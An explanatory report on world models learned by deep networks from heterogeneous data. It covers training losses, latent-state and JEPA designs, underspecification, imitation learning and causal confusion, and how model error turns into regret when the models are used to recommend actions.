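# Deep learning from unstructured data, and how reliable the resulting world models are for recommending actions

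## Data, models and recommendations: the basic concepts

A world model, in machine learning, is a program that predicts how a situation will develop, usually depending on what someone does in it. Engineers build most current ones by deep learning, which means fitting a very large mathematical function to recorded examples, often a mixture of written notes, photographs, video, sound, sensor readings and tables of numbers. Robot makers want world models so that a robot's software can compare several ways of reaching for a cup before the arm moves. Hospitals want to predict how a patient would respond to different drugs. A person or another program then uses the prediction to choose an action. A small error in the prediction may not affect that choice or may ruin it, and much of the research tries to find out when each happens.

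### Unstructured and heterogeneous data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines structured data in its *Big Data Interoperability Framework* as data with a predefined data model, meaning that its fields are fixed in advance. A blood test in a hospital record is structured because it has fields for the test name, value, unit and sample time. Unstructured data has no predefined model. Examples from the same patient's record are a nurse's note ("slept badly, breathing easier sitting up") and a chest scan, which a computer stores as a grid of brightness values. Both have structure in the ordinary sense, since the note has grammar and the scan shows anatomy, but neither has a field such as "breathing: better". A program has to extract such information from the words or pixels.

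Heterogeneous data combines several kinds of data, from several sources, in one training set. NIST calls this variety. The hospital record is heterogeneous, and its parts arrive at very different rates: a heart monitor gives a reading every second, the laboratory perhaps one result a day, and the scanner one scan in a whole stay. A robot's log also mixes kinds of data and sampling rates, with camera video recorded alongside the commands that the control software sent to each motor. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists this mismatch of sampling rates among the basic problems that a model of the physical world must handle.

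The motor commands take up little space in the log, but they matter because they let a reader match each action to what followed it in the video. Ordinary web video shows motion with no record of the commands behind it. The Shanghai team nevertheless assume, without measuring it, that only the open internet holds physical data diverse enough to train a general model, and that robot recordings will stay scarce by comparison. *DreamDojo* (2026), a robot world model trained on large collections of human video, is one attempt to use the more plentiful material.

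### What a deep network is

A deep network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Text, images and readings first become lists of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's output is the prediction. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with new batches, often millions of times.

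When a model is trained to predict what comes next, such as the next video frame or blood value, the right answer is already in the record. Nobody has to label the data, which is a large part of why such big mixed collections are usable at all. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples in the collection closely, but it does not check them against situations missing from the collection.

### The vocabulary, on a drive to the station

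Suppose a driver wants to catch a train, and a navigation app recommends one of two routes, over the bridge or round the ring road. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, the traffic on each road, the weather and a lorry about to break down. The app has no direct access to the state. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains that an agent receives only observations, which give a partial view of the state. The app's observations are speeds from other drivers' phones, roadside camera images and typed reports of accidents. Many models compress their observations into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The list can be short. *World Models*, a broad survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an early system that reduced each video-game frame of 64 by 64 pixels to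 32 numbers.

The *action* is the route or, in more detail, the turn at each junction. The *outcome* is the arrival time. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. Examples include "take the bridge unless it is raining" and a network that turns camera images into steering commands.

The *world model* predicts how the traffic and the car's position will change. In the notation of *DreamDojo*, it draws the next state from a probability distribution that depends on the present state and the action:

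p(next state | present state, action)

For the driver, the model might predict the situation one minute from now, given the current traffic and a turn onto the bridge. The app can feed that prediction back in as the new present state and predict the next minute. Thirty repetitions give a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of steps for the whole drive. Any error in the first minute is also carried into later predictions, and Zidan and colleagues describe this compounding of errors as a long-standing difficulty in learning such models from images. A *planner* compares the rollouts for the two routes and picks the route with the earlier predicted arrival.

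Suppose the model predicts 24 minutes by the bridge and 30 by the ring road, so the planner recommends the bridge. On such mornings, the bridge actually takes 35 minutes on average and the ring road 31. *Model error* is the difference between what the world model predicts and what happens on average, here 11 minutes for the bridge and one for the ring road. *Regret* is how much worse the chosen action is on average than the best available one, here four minutes. Because regret is based on averages, recommending the faster route is still right even if a freak accident delays the driver. A driver who takes the bridge never finds out how long the ring road would have taken, so the app's records contain the trip time but not the regret.

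*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. If the app's developers trained it on ordinary weekdays, distribution shift occurs on the morning of a city marathon and in the week after a new bridge opens.

### Three questions that people run together

Calling a model accurate can mean at least three things: that it predicts well on cases like its training data, that it predicts well on other kinds of cases, or that acting on it leads to good outcomes.

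Developers can easily test a model on familiar cases. They hold back some of the weekday drives, train on the rest and compare the model's predictions with the held-back drives. Good results don't show that the model will predict well during the marathon, because the held-back drives come from the same weekdays as the training set. Testing that requires data from other days or another town.

Predictive accuracy is an even less reliable guide to outcomes, because a model can predict poorly and still lead to good decisions, or predict well on average and lead to bad ones. A model that underestimates the travel time of every route by fifteen minutes predicts poorly, and a driver who relies on it will arrive later than expected. But it ranks the routes correctly, so the route it leads to has zero regret. A model that is one minute out on nineteen routes and fifteen minutes too low on the twentieth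 has an average error of only 1.7 minutes. But the planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time, and a fifteen-minute underestimate can easily put the wrong route at the top of the list.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The planner chooses an action because the model overestimates how good it is. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller, the part of their system that picks actions, entirely inside a learned model of a video game. They reported that making the model's version of the game noisier and more uncertain helped to stop the controller from exploiting the model's flaws. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines model error by its effect on planning, not by statistical fit. The motive is sound, but the definition combines two quantities, leaving no term for the error of a model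 that is off by the same fifteen minutes on every route and so doesn't affect which route is chosen. It is clearer to use *model error* for the gap in prediction and *regret* for the loss that results from the choice.

Acting on a model also changes the cases it is later applied to. If the app sends two thousand cars over the bridge, traffic there will no longer match the records. Past drivers also had reasons for their routes that the records may omit, a problem called confounding. People do not always follow advice, so the outcome depends on the driver as well as the software.

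### The senses of "world model"

World Labs, a company that builds such systems, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded phrases in AI. Robotics researchers mostly mean a predictor that takes an action as input, as in the example of the drive, while many others mean a video generator. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind world model that turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. Its successor, announced in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*.

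These generators respond to a user's movements, so the line between them and world models in the roboticists' sense is not sharp. The difference is the standard a prediction has to meet. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot over a city whose buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets below. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, therefore do not call a system a world model if it merely produces plausible video. They require the predicted future to change with the robot's action in a way that supports a decision. Conversely, the Shanghai team point out that a model may hold a compact, useful summary of the situation and still produce ugly images of it.

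The term "world model" is also applied to language models, the text predictors behind chatbots. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a language model amounts to learning a world model. A 2026 article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes the best-known evidence for this. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and then found the positions of the pieces represented inside the network. When they changed that internal board, the model's treatment of the game changed too. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, is still not persuaded and calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules, so the result doesn't show what a model trained on much of the web contains.

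The competing definitions of a world model share a common core. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) compares NVIDIA's definition, which centres on generating video, with that of Hafner and colleagues, who predict latent states from actions. It concludes that both aim at an internal representation of how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Zidan and colleagues offer a usable test: a predictor is a world model if it predicts what follows from specific actions, can run for many steps, and produces results that are used in a decision.

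From here on, "world model" means a learned predictor of how a situation develops, usually given an action, because this is the sense that matters for recommending actions. A world model is *implicit* when researchers must infer it from the behavior of a network trained for something else, as with Othello. World Labs also counts planners as world models. This report distinguishes the two because a bad recommendation can come from a wrong prediction or from a poor search through good predictions, and the remedies differ.

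### From Craik's small-scale model to learned simulators

The idea predates modern computers. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thought works by modelling. The Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914* records that he spent the Second World War studying the human factor in the design of cockpits and military control panels. In his account, a person translates outside events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise.

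Craik's favourite examples were machines. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations so that the result follows the water level at a given place. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank because it was cheaper than a full-size ship. For Craik, a model had to work in the same way as the original "in the aspects under consideration". He concluded that because a model differs from what it imitates, it is bound to break down somewhere.

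Hou and colleagues trace the idea from there through the control theory of the 1970s to machine learning. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an additional network, the world model, trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In the same period, Richard Sutton's Dyna design combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. The approach became prominent in deep learning much later. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to compress the images of a game and another to predict how the compressed images change. A small controller practised inside these predictions and then worked in the real game. Later systems did not reconstruct images. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the quantities its planner needs, so its model, like Craik's tide predictor, does not have to look like what it represents. Zidan and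 colleagues credit MuZero with superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

Kelvin's machine embodied a known theory of tides, and its builder chose which aspects of the tides to preserve. In a learned model, by contrast, the training data and the fitting procedure determine what is preserved, and nobody can tell from the weights where the model stops resembling what it represents.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

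So researchers have to find the points of failure by other means. One is to assume a limit on the model's error and prove how large the regret can become. Such proofs address the results of acting, but only as far as their assumptions hold, and they usually describe the worst case rather than the typical one. Another is to run controlled experiments in a small artificial town whose rules the researchers wrote. They can then check whether a network has learned those rules, and can measure regret exactly because they can drive both routes. These experiments can't show how often the same failures occur in a real town.

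Tests on new data measure how well a model predicts under different conditions, such as when the app trained in one city is used in another, or on the morning of the marathon. Monitoring measures the same thing on new cases while the system is in use, and it detects changes that nobody thought to test for. Neither method shows what would have happened if someone had taken a different route.

Two kinds of evidence directly address the results of acting on recommendations. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from records of decisions made under another policy, for instance how a new route rule would have served last year's drivers. It puts no one at risk, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about why those drivers chose their routes. In a randomised trial, chance decides which drivers receive the recommendations, so any other differences between the groups are due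 to chance. A trial can therefore show whether drivers who are given the advice, including those who ignore it, do better than drivers who are not, though only for the drivers, roads and app version studied.

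## How deep networks build a model from mixed data

Most current systems cut each kind of data into small pieces, turn each piece into a vector (a list of numbers), and train a network to predict pieces hidden from it. They differ mainly in what the network has to predict, and that choice largely determines which facts about a situation the model retains.

### From raw data to vectors

The pieces are called *tokens*. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The program keeps a table that gives each token in its vocabulary a vector, called the token's *embedding*. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the network's weights, so tokens that help to predict similar things end up with similar embeddings.

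Images have no vocabulary, so the program cuts them into patches. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model from Meta that uses blocks 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks. Late in training, the team used clips of 64 frames at 384 by 384 pixels, which give 18,432 blocks. The model multiplies each block's colour values by learned weights to turn the block into a vector.

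Actions must also be converted into vectors. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system trained mostly on recordings of the video game Minecraft. Dreamer 4 looks up an embedding for each key press and mouse movement and adds the embeddings together.

Numerical readings are easier to convert but vary widely in size. A heart rate may be 80 and a platelet count 250,000, and a network that receives both unchanged will react mostly to the platelet count. The earlier system DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), compresses numerical inputs with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 80 into 4.4 and 250,000 into 12.4 and also works for negative numbers.

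The usual network for combining the vectors is a transformer. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. For example, attention can add information from the patch of a chest scan that shows fluid to the vector for the word "breathing" in a nurse's note. When the task is to predict the future, the program blocks attention to later time steps, because the network could otherwise copy the answer.

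### The prediction loss

The *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the standard next-token loss is

loss = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a note reads "slept badly again", and the network gave "slept" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "badly" 0.5 after "slept", and "again" 0.25 after both. The three terms are 1.61, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is 3.69, or 1.23 per token. If training raises the probability of "badly" to 0.8, its term falls to 0.22 and the total to 3.22. A token to which the network had given only a 1% chance would cost 4.61 by itself, so confident mistakes are expensive.

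The loss cannot always reach zero. If half of all notes that begin with "slept" continue with "badly" and half with "well", and nothing earlier in the record indicates which, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for each. The average loss term for that word then cannot fall below 0.69, however much data the developers add. A high loss can therefore mean the model is poor or the events are hard to predict, and developers cannot tell which from the loss alone.

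Some systems, such as V-JEPA 2, train on video clips with blocks missing and learn to predict the hidden parts instead of the next part. Video generators mostly learn by removing noise. The program mixes a recorded frame with random noise, and the network learns to recover the clean frame. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A typical generator of this kind, called a diffusion model, needs 64 steps or more, while Dreamer 4 needs four per frame.

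### Four designs and what training makes them get right

A sequence model treats a record as a string of events. A hospital stay becomes admission, test, result, drug, next result, discharge, and the network learns to predict each event from those before it. The string includes both doctors' orders and patients' responses, so the model learns to predict both. To ask about a drug, a user adds it to the string and has the model predict what comes next. The prediction will resemble what followed that drug in the records, so any confounding in the records carries over to it.

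Companies do not always trust such a model with the forecast. IBM's *Beyond language* describes the company's systems for managing industrial equipment, in which language models read manuals and harmonise maintenance records, while separate models trained on operating data make the forecasts. Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an IBM engineer, explains that inventing a machine's state can trigger a real repair, whereas inventing a reference in a summary is a nuisance. This is a vendor's account of its own products, but the distinction is sensible.

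An action-conditioned video generator must predict the frames that follow an action. *PAN* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses an encoder to turn the current short chunk of video into a latent state. An adapted language model predicts the next latent state from the earlier ones and a written instruction, such as to move towards an object. A video generator then generates the next chunk, and the loss measures how much it differs from the recorded one. Most video generators produce a whole clip from one prompt, so they can't make each segment depend on the result of the previous action.

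The loss in this design rewards footage that resembles the recordings, which can conflict with showing the effect of the action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap had a person play inside several learned versions of Minecraft. In Oasis, an older version, the player placed a few blocks and the model soon added large structures that nobody had built, probably because people in the recordings who start a wall usually finish it.

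Latent-state models, the third design, predict a compact summary and do most of their work there. DreamerV3 is the standard example. At each time step t it computes

- a memory, h(t), from the previous memory, latent state and action
- a latent state, z(t), from the memory and the new image
- a prediction of z(t) from the memory alone, without the image
- the reward, whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the image, all from h(t) and z(t)

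The *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going, such as points in a game. The loss has three parts. The first measures errors in predicting the image, the reward and the continuation signal. The second trains the latent state predicted without the image to match the one computed with it. The third, which has a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder to make its latent states easier to predict. This could lead to a latent state that never changes, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off the second and third parts whenever they are already small.

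Once trained, the model can produce rollouts without new images. DreamerV3's rollouts run for 16 steps. Newer models keep the same parts but use newer networks inside them. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, experiments with three Dreamer-style models that differ in how they carry information through time. Dreamer 4 is a hybrid that has a video generator's denoising network but predicts compressed frames and learns rewards on top of them.

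MuZero, the fourth design, drops the image altogether. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train three functions together. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a *value*, the total reward to be expected from there on. In training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics function for five steps, and adds up the errors:

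loss = sum over the steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights

The training loss has no term comparing the hidden state with the board or the screen, and Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game. A MuZero-style model of the drive to the station could treat a jam from roadworks and a jam from an accident as the same if they caused the same delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to mixed data from a network of drones, whose positions, message queues, packet losses and battery levels would all feed into one hidden state.

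MuZero's hidden state keeps only what its current goal requires, so it may lack what a new goal needs, for example if the driver decides to save fuel instead of time. Its training targets are also less reliable than a recorded image, because its policy targets, and part of its value targets in long games, come from its own search through predicted moves.

### Whether to predict every detail

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris, argues that world models should not generate images. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, note that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the position of each blade of grass in a field, which a generator would also have to produce. AMI Labs accepts that generative training has worked extremely well for language but considers it a poor fit for sensor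 data, which are continuous and noisy. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a network that must reproduce texture and lighting has less capacity for information that affects reasoning or action.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the known part of the data into a vector and another encodes the part to be predicted. A predictor then computes the second vector from the first, and the loss is the distance between the computed vector and the actual one. *ActField* (2026) gives the version with actions, where h(t) is the encoded frame at time t and F is the predictor:

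loss = average distance between F(h(t), a(t)) and h(t+1)

Nothing has to turn h back into pixels, so the encoder can omit the grass without penalty. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that a missing part of an image can be filled in many ways, so a model that may output only one of them will be wrong most of the time. A JEPA's encoder can map many of these possibilities to the same vector.

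The weakness of the scheme is *collapse*. If the encoder outputs zeros for every frame, a predictor that also outputs zeros has zero loss. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) calls preventing this a central design issue. To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly. Another method penalises the network when any number in the vector varies too little between examples, or when two numbers rise and fall together. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a JEPA from pixels without rewards, so that its model, unlike MuZero's, is not tied to one task.

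The PAN team defend generation on the ground that a purely latent loss, which they call a loose surrogate, never checks the model against an observation. They argue that a detail the target vector expresses only weakly is lost, even if it affects what happens next. With a decoder in the training loop, anything the encoder discards shows up as an error in the reconstructed video. To answer the objection about grass, they have PAN generate each chunk of video from a partly noised version of the one before, which reduces the influence of incidental detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes a position between PAN's and LeCun's. It agrees with LeCun that exact pixels should not be the goal, but it values reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed state has lost, and argues that only testing can settle how much the loss matters.

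Each side overstates its case. A red traffic light may occupy 10 by 10 pixels in a frame of 256 by 256, about 0.15% of the picture. A decoder that gives it the wrong colour adds very little to the reconstruction error, so PAN's safeguard is weak where a small detail has large effects. A JEPA may also lose the light, because nobody can predict from a short clip when it will change, and leaving it out of the encoding lowers the prediction loss. The terms that prevent collapse may still keep it in. LeCun's argument works for detail that is both unpredictable and irrelevant. Grass is usually both, but a lorry about to break down is unpredictable and affects which route is faster. The point about multiple futures is also weaker against diffusion models, which can draw a different future each time.

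*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some direct evidence for LeCun's side. Predicting latent vectors was more robust than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable and planning tasks were difficult. But neither choice should always be better, according to its analysis, because the length of the latent vector controls a trade-off between how well the model can approximate the dynamics and how much error comes from limited data.

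Recent systems combine both approaches. Dreamer 4 learns to compress images by reconstructing them, then predicts in the compressed form. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) keeps the JEPA loss and adds training objectives that tie the vectors to the physical state and its changes.

### Problems that come with mixed data

Training on mixed data requires deciding how much each source counts. V-JEPA 2's training collection combines four video sources and one set of photographs. A source with 168 hours of first-person video supplies 5.6% of the training samples, while one built from well over a million hours of YouTube supplies 18.8%. Assran and colleagues set these shares by manual tuning. They also repeat each photograph 16 times to make a clip that the video model can process. Photographs make up a quarter of the samples, so a quarter of the training samples contain no motion.

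They also filtered the YouTube material, keeping scenes that resembled four smaller video collections and reducing content such as cartoons. The filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points on tests of recognising actions and objects. It improves the model for scenes of the chosen kind but leaves less material for learning about others.

Differences in how data are recorded can mislead a network more directly. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients and scans them in bed with a portable machine, while another scans mostly outpatients on a fixed machine, and the two machines produce images with slightly different contrast. A network trained on both sets of images can lower its loss by predicting who will die partly from the contrast. If the outpatient clinic then buys a portable scanner, the network will overestimate its patients' risk of dying.

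Missing inputs cause a similar problem, although the technical part is manageable. Dreamer 4 trains its image encoder with a random share of patches removed, up to 90%, so that it learns to cope with gaps. The encoder can also combine whatever kinds of data are available into a few summary tokens. But gaps in real records are rarely random. A doctor orders a blood test because a patient looks unwell, so the presence of a result is informative whatever its value. A model that learns this can predict well, but it becomes less accurate if the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, because having a result no longer indicates that a patient looked unwell.

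Missing action labels are the largest gap, since nearly all video on the internet lacks them. Assran and colleagues first trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on over a million hours of video without actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, which receives a robot arm's commands and position, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This reduces the amount of robot data needed, but the predictor can only use information that the frozen encoder retains. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) extends the approach by training both the encoder and the predictor on action-free video before the robot stage.

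Dreamer 4 trains on video with and without recorded actions in a single stage. When a clip has no actions, the program supplies a learned vector that in effect stands for "action unknown". The model must then allow for everything the player might have done, but it can make a narrower prediction when the action is known. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how much of the video needs recorded actions. They trained on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but revealed the actions for only part of it, then compared the model's predictions with held-out recordings. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0 for a model trained without actions to 100 for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53 on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75 on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, it scored 85 and 100.

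In a harder version, the researchers revealed actions only for the game's ordinary landscape and tested the model in two other regions, one full of lava and one of black towers, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. It scored 76 and 80. The result is encouraging for learning from web video, but this test was easier because the keys do the same things in every region of Minecraft. Web video shows actions by many different human bodies, which move differently from a robot's gripper.

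### Why a low loss does not settle which model was learned

Suppose the navigation app's records contain only two kinds of morning. On dry mornings in the school holidays the bridge took 20 minutes, and on wet mornings in term time it took 30. One model adds ten minutes for rain, and another adds ten minutes for school traffic. Both match every trip in the records, so their losses are identical. On a wet morning in the holidays, the rain model predicts 30 minutes and the school model predicts 20. If the ring road takes 25 minutes, the rain model recommends the ring road and the school model recommends the bridge, so one of them recommends the slower route.

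This is called *underspecification*. More than one model fits the data equally well, as measured by the loss, but the models disagree on cases outside the data. Trips from a few wet holiday mornings would help decide between them, but another million trips on the same two kinds of morning would not. Without those wet holiday trips, the choice depends on factors unrelated to traffic, such as the arbitrary starting weights, the order of the examples and the design of the network. Deep networks have so many weights that many different models can usually fit even a large dataset.

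Some of the differences between networks are harmless. If two networks store the same information in a different order in their latent states, and each network's later layers match its order, they make the same predictions everywhere. A difference matters only when their predictions would differ for some situation or action that could come up. Whether a network has found the true rules behind its data is a separate and harder question.

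MuZero's design makes underspecification easy to see because its loss covers so few quantities. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain that for any set of policies, a whole class of models can predict those policies' values correctly, but a model in that class can be wrong about policies outside the set. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

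The models became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the training data. He and colleagues found that this affects MuZero less partly because its search favours actions to which its learned policy already assigns a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. This is a drawback for anyone who wants new advice, because a planner looking for an improvement has to compare the usual actions with ones that people or programs rarely took. Those rare actions make up little of the training data, so errors about them add little to the loss.

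## How a model's predictions become a recommended action

A navigation app that recommends "the most likely route" could mean either of two routes. One is the route that drivers in its records usually took in such a situation. The other is the route most likely to get this driver to the station on time. Imitation learning estimates the first, and planning looks for the second:

- imitation: p(action | situation)
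- planning: p(goal reached | situation, action)

A system can learn to imitate people from records of what they did, without a world model or a stated goal. Planning requires both, and it may recommend an action that hardly anyone has taken.

### The avenue and the bridge

Suppose an app has records of 1,000 drivers who made the same trip. Of these, 800 took the avenue, which always takes 20 minutes. The other 200 took the bridge, which takes 12 minutes when it is open and 60 when it is closed. The world model predicts a 0.1 probability that the bridge will be closed.

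A network trained by imitation gives the avenue a probability of 0.8 and recommends it without using trip times. It would still recommend the avenue if that route took two hours, as long as most drivers used it.

A planner that minimises expected time compares 20 minutes for the avenue with 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 16.8 minutes for the bridge, and recommends the bridge. If the driver's train leaves in 30 minutes, the objective changes to maximising the chance of arriving within 30 minutes. The planner then recommends the avenue, which is certain to be fast enough, over the bridge, which has a 90% chance. Imitation also led to the avenue, but for an unrelated reason. If the train leaves in 15 minutes, the planner recommends the bridge because the avenue would take too long.

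Suppose the bridge is actually closed one morning in five. Its average time is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 60 = 21.6 minutes, so the planner that minimises expected time has recommended the slower route, with a regret of 1.6 minutes. For a closure probability q, the bridge takes 12 + 48q minutes on average, which equals the avenue's 20 minutes at q = 1/6. A prediction of 0.1 therefore does no harm if the true probability is 0.15, but makes the planner choose the slower route if it is 0.2. The same error makes no difference to the driver with 30 minutes, because any chance of a closure favours the avenue.

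The rule for choosing an action can also fail. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action counts the bridge as 12 minutes as long as closures affect fewer than half of all mornings. It therefore recommends the bridge even when it has estimated the probability of closure correctly. A recommendation depends on the prediction, the objective and the choice rule, and a flaw in any of them can lead to a bad recommendation.

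### Imitation

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic method, behaviour cloning. Developers collect demonstrations by an expert, choose a network that turns a situation into an action and a loss that measures how much its actions differ from the expert's, and then adjust the network's weights to reduce that loss.

If the network outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action, as in next-token prediction. For the 1,000 drivers, a network that gives the avenue 0.8 and the bridge 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. The loss would be 0.69 for an even split and 0.93 for a network that gave the avenue 0.99. It is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of drivers who took each route, and so *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes the objective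 as matching the human's policy. The program still needs a rule for choosing an action from these probabilities. Drawing at random from them sends one driver in five over the bridge, while always taking the most probable action sends everybody down the avenue.

Imitation can benefit from knowledge that nobody wrote down. Perhaps the 800 drivers avoided the bridge because closures had delayed them before. But imitation also copies habits and mistakes, and it has little data for situations the experts never encountered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes how a robot's slightly misaligned grasp can produce a view that appears in no demonstration. In this kind of distribution shift, which the policy itself causes, the next action is less reliable and may lead to an even less familiar view.

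### Causal confusion

A network can also learn to reproduce the right action by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the first network can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. The second network has less information, but because it can't use the light, it has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

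*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the hazard on the road causes both the lit lamp and the driver's continued braking, so the two occur together even though the lamp is not a reason to brake. Testing on recordings held back from training can't reveal the problem, because the same driver produced them and the lamp predicts braking just as well in them.

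De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding such a cue to simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they drew a small number on the screen to show the player's previous action. A network trained with the number predicted the actions in held-back demonstrations better than one trained without it, but scored worse when it played. Since the networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, the number must have caused the difference.

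Their evidence from realistic driving is less direct. They cite another team's experiment in a video game with near-photographic streets, which compared a network that received the car's recent path with one that did not. The network with the history did better on held-back recordings but averaged about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This is consistent with causal confusion, but the spread around both averages was wide, and the comparison does not identify the cue the network relied on.

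*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the case where the misleading cue is the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Current robots still have this problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three recent robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on packing a simulated fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table. The robot packed one and then turned to the fries, so the sight of a single burger always came just before the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and reached for the fries. The researchers also asked for fries and then a drink, although every training sequence had started with a burger. The policies succeeded 40% to 75% of the time on sequences seen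 in training but only 0% to 15% of the time on this new one, where the robots tended to reach for the burger.

Combining robot recordings from several sources can create misleading cues that no single source contains, as with the scans from two hospitals. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a real robot using recordings that always paired one instruction with camera position A and another with position B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in position A, the robot carried out the first instruction, because the policy had learned to act on the camera position and ignore the words.

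Xing and colleagues measure how closely task and camera position go together on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large sources that share no tasks and no positions, the value is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and positions inside the two sources, in bits. If each source has one task and one position, C is 0 and the value is 1. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common positions in each, every one of the four sets contributes 3 bits, so C is 12 and the value falls to 0.25. The fall is somewhat misleading, since each camera position still belongs to only one source and reveals which eight tasks to expect. Filming the same tasks from the same positions in both sources attacks the problem more directly, and Xing and colleagues also recommend such overlap.

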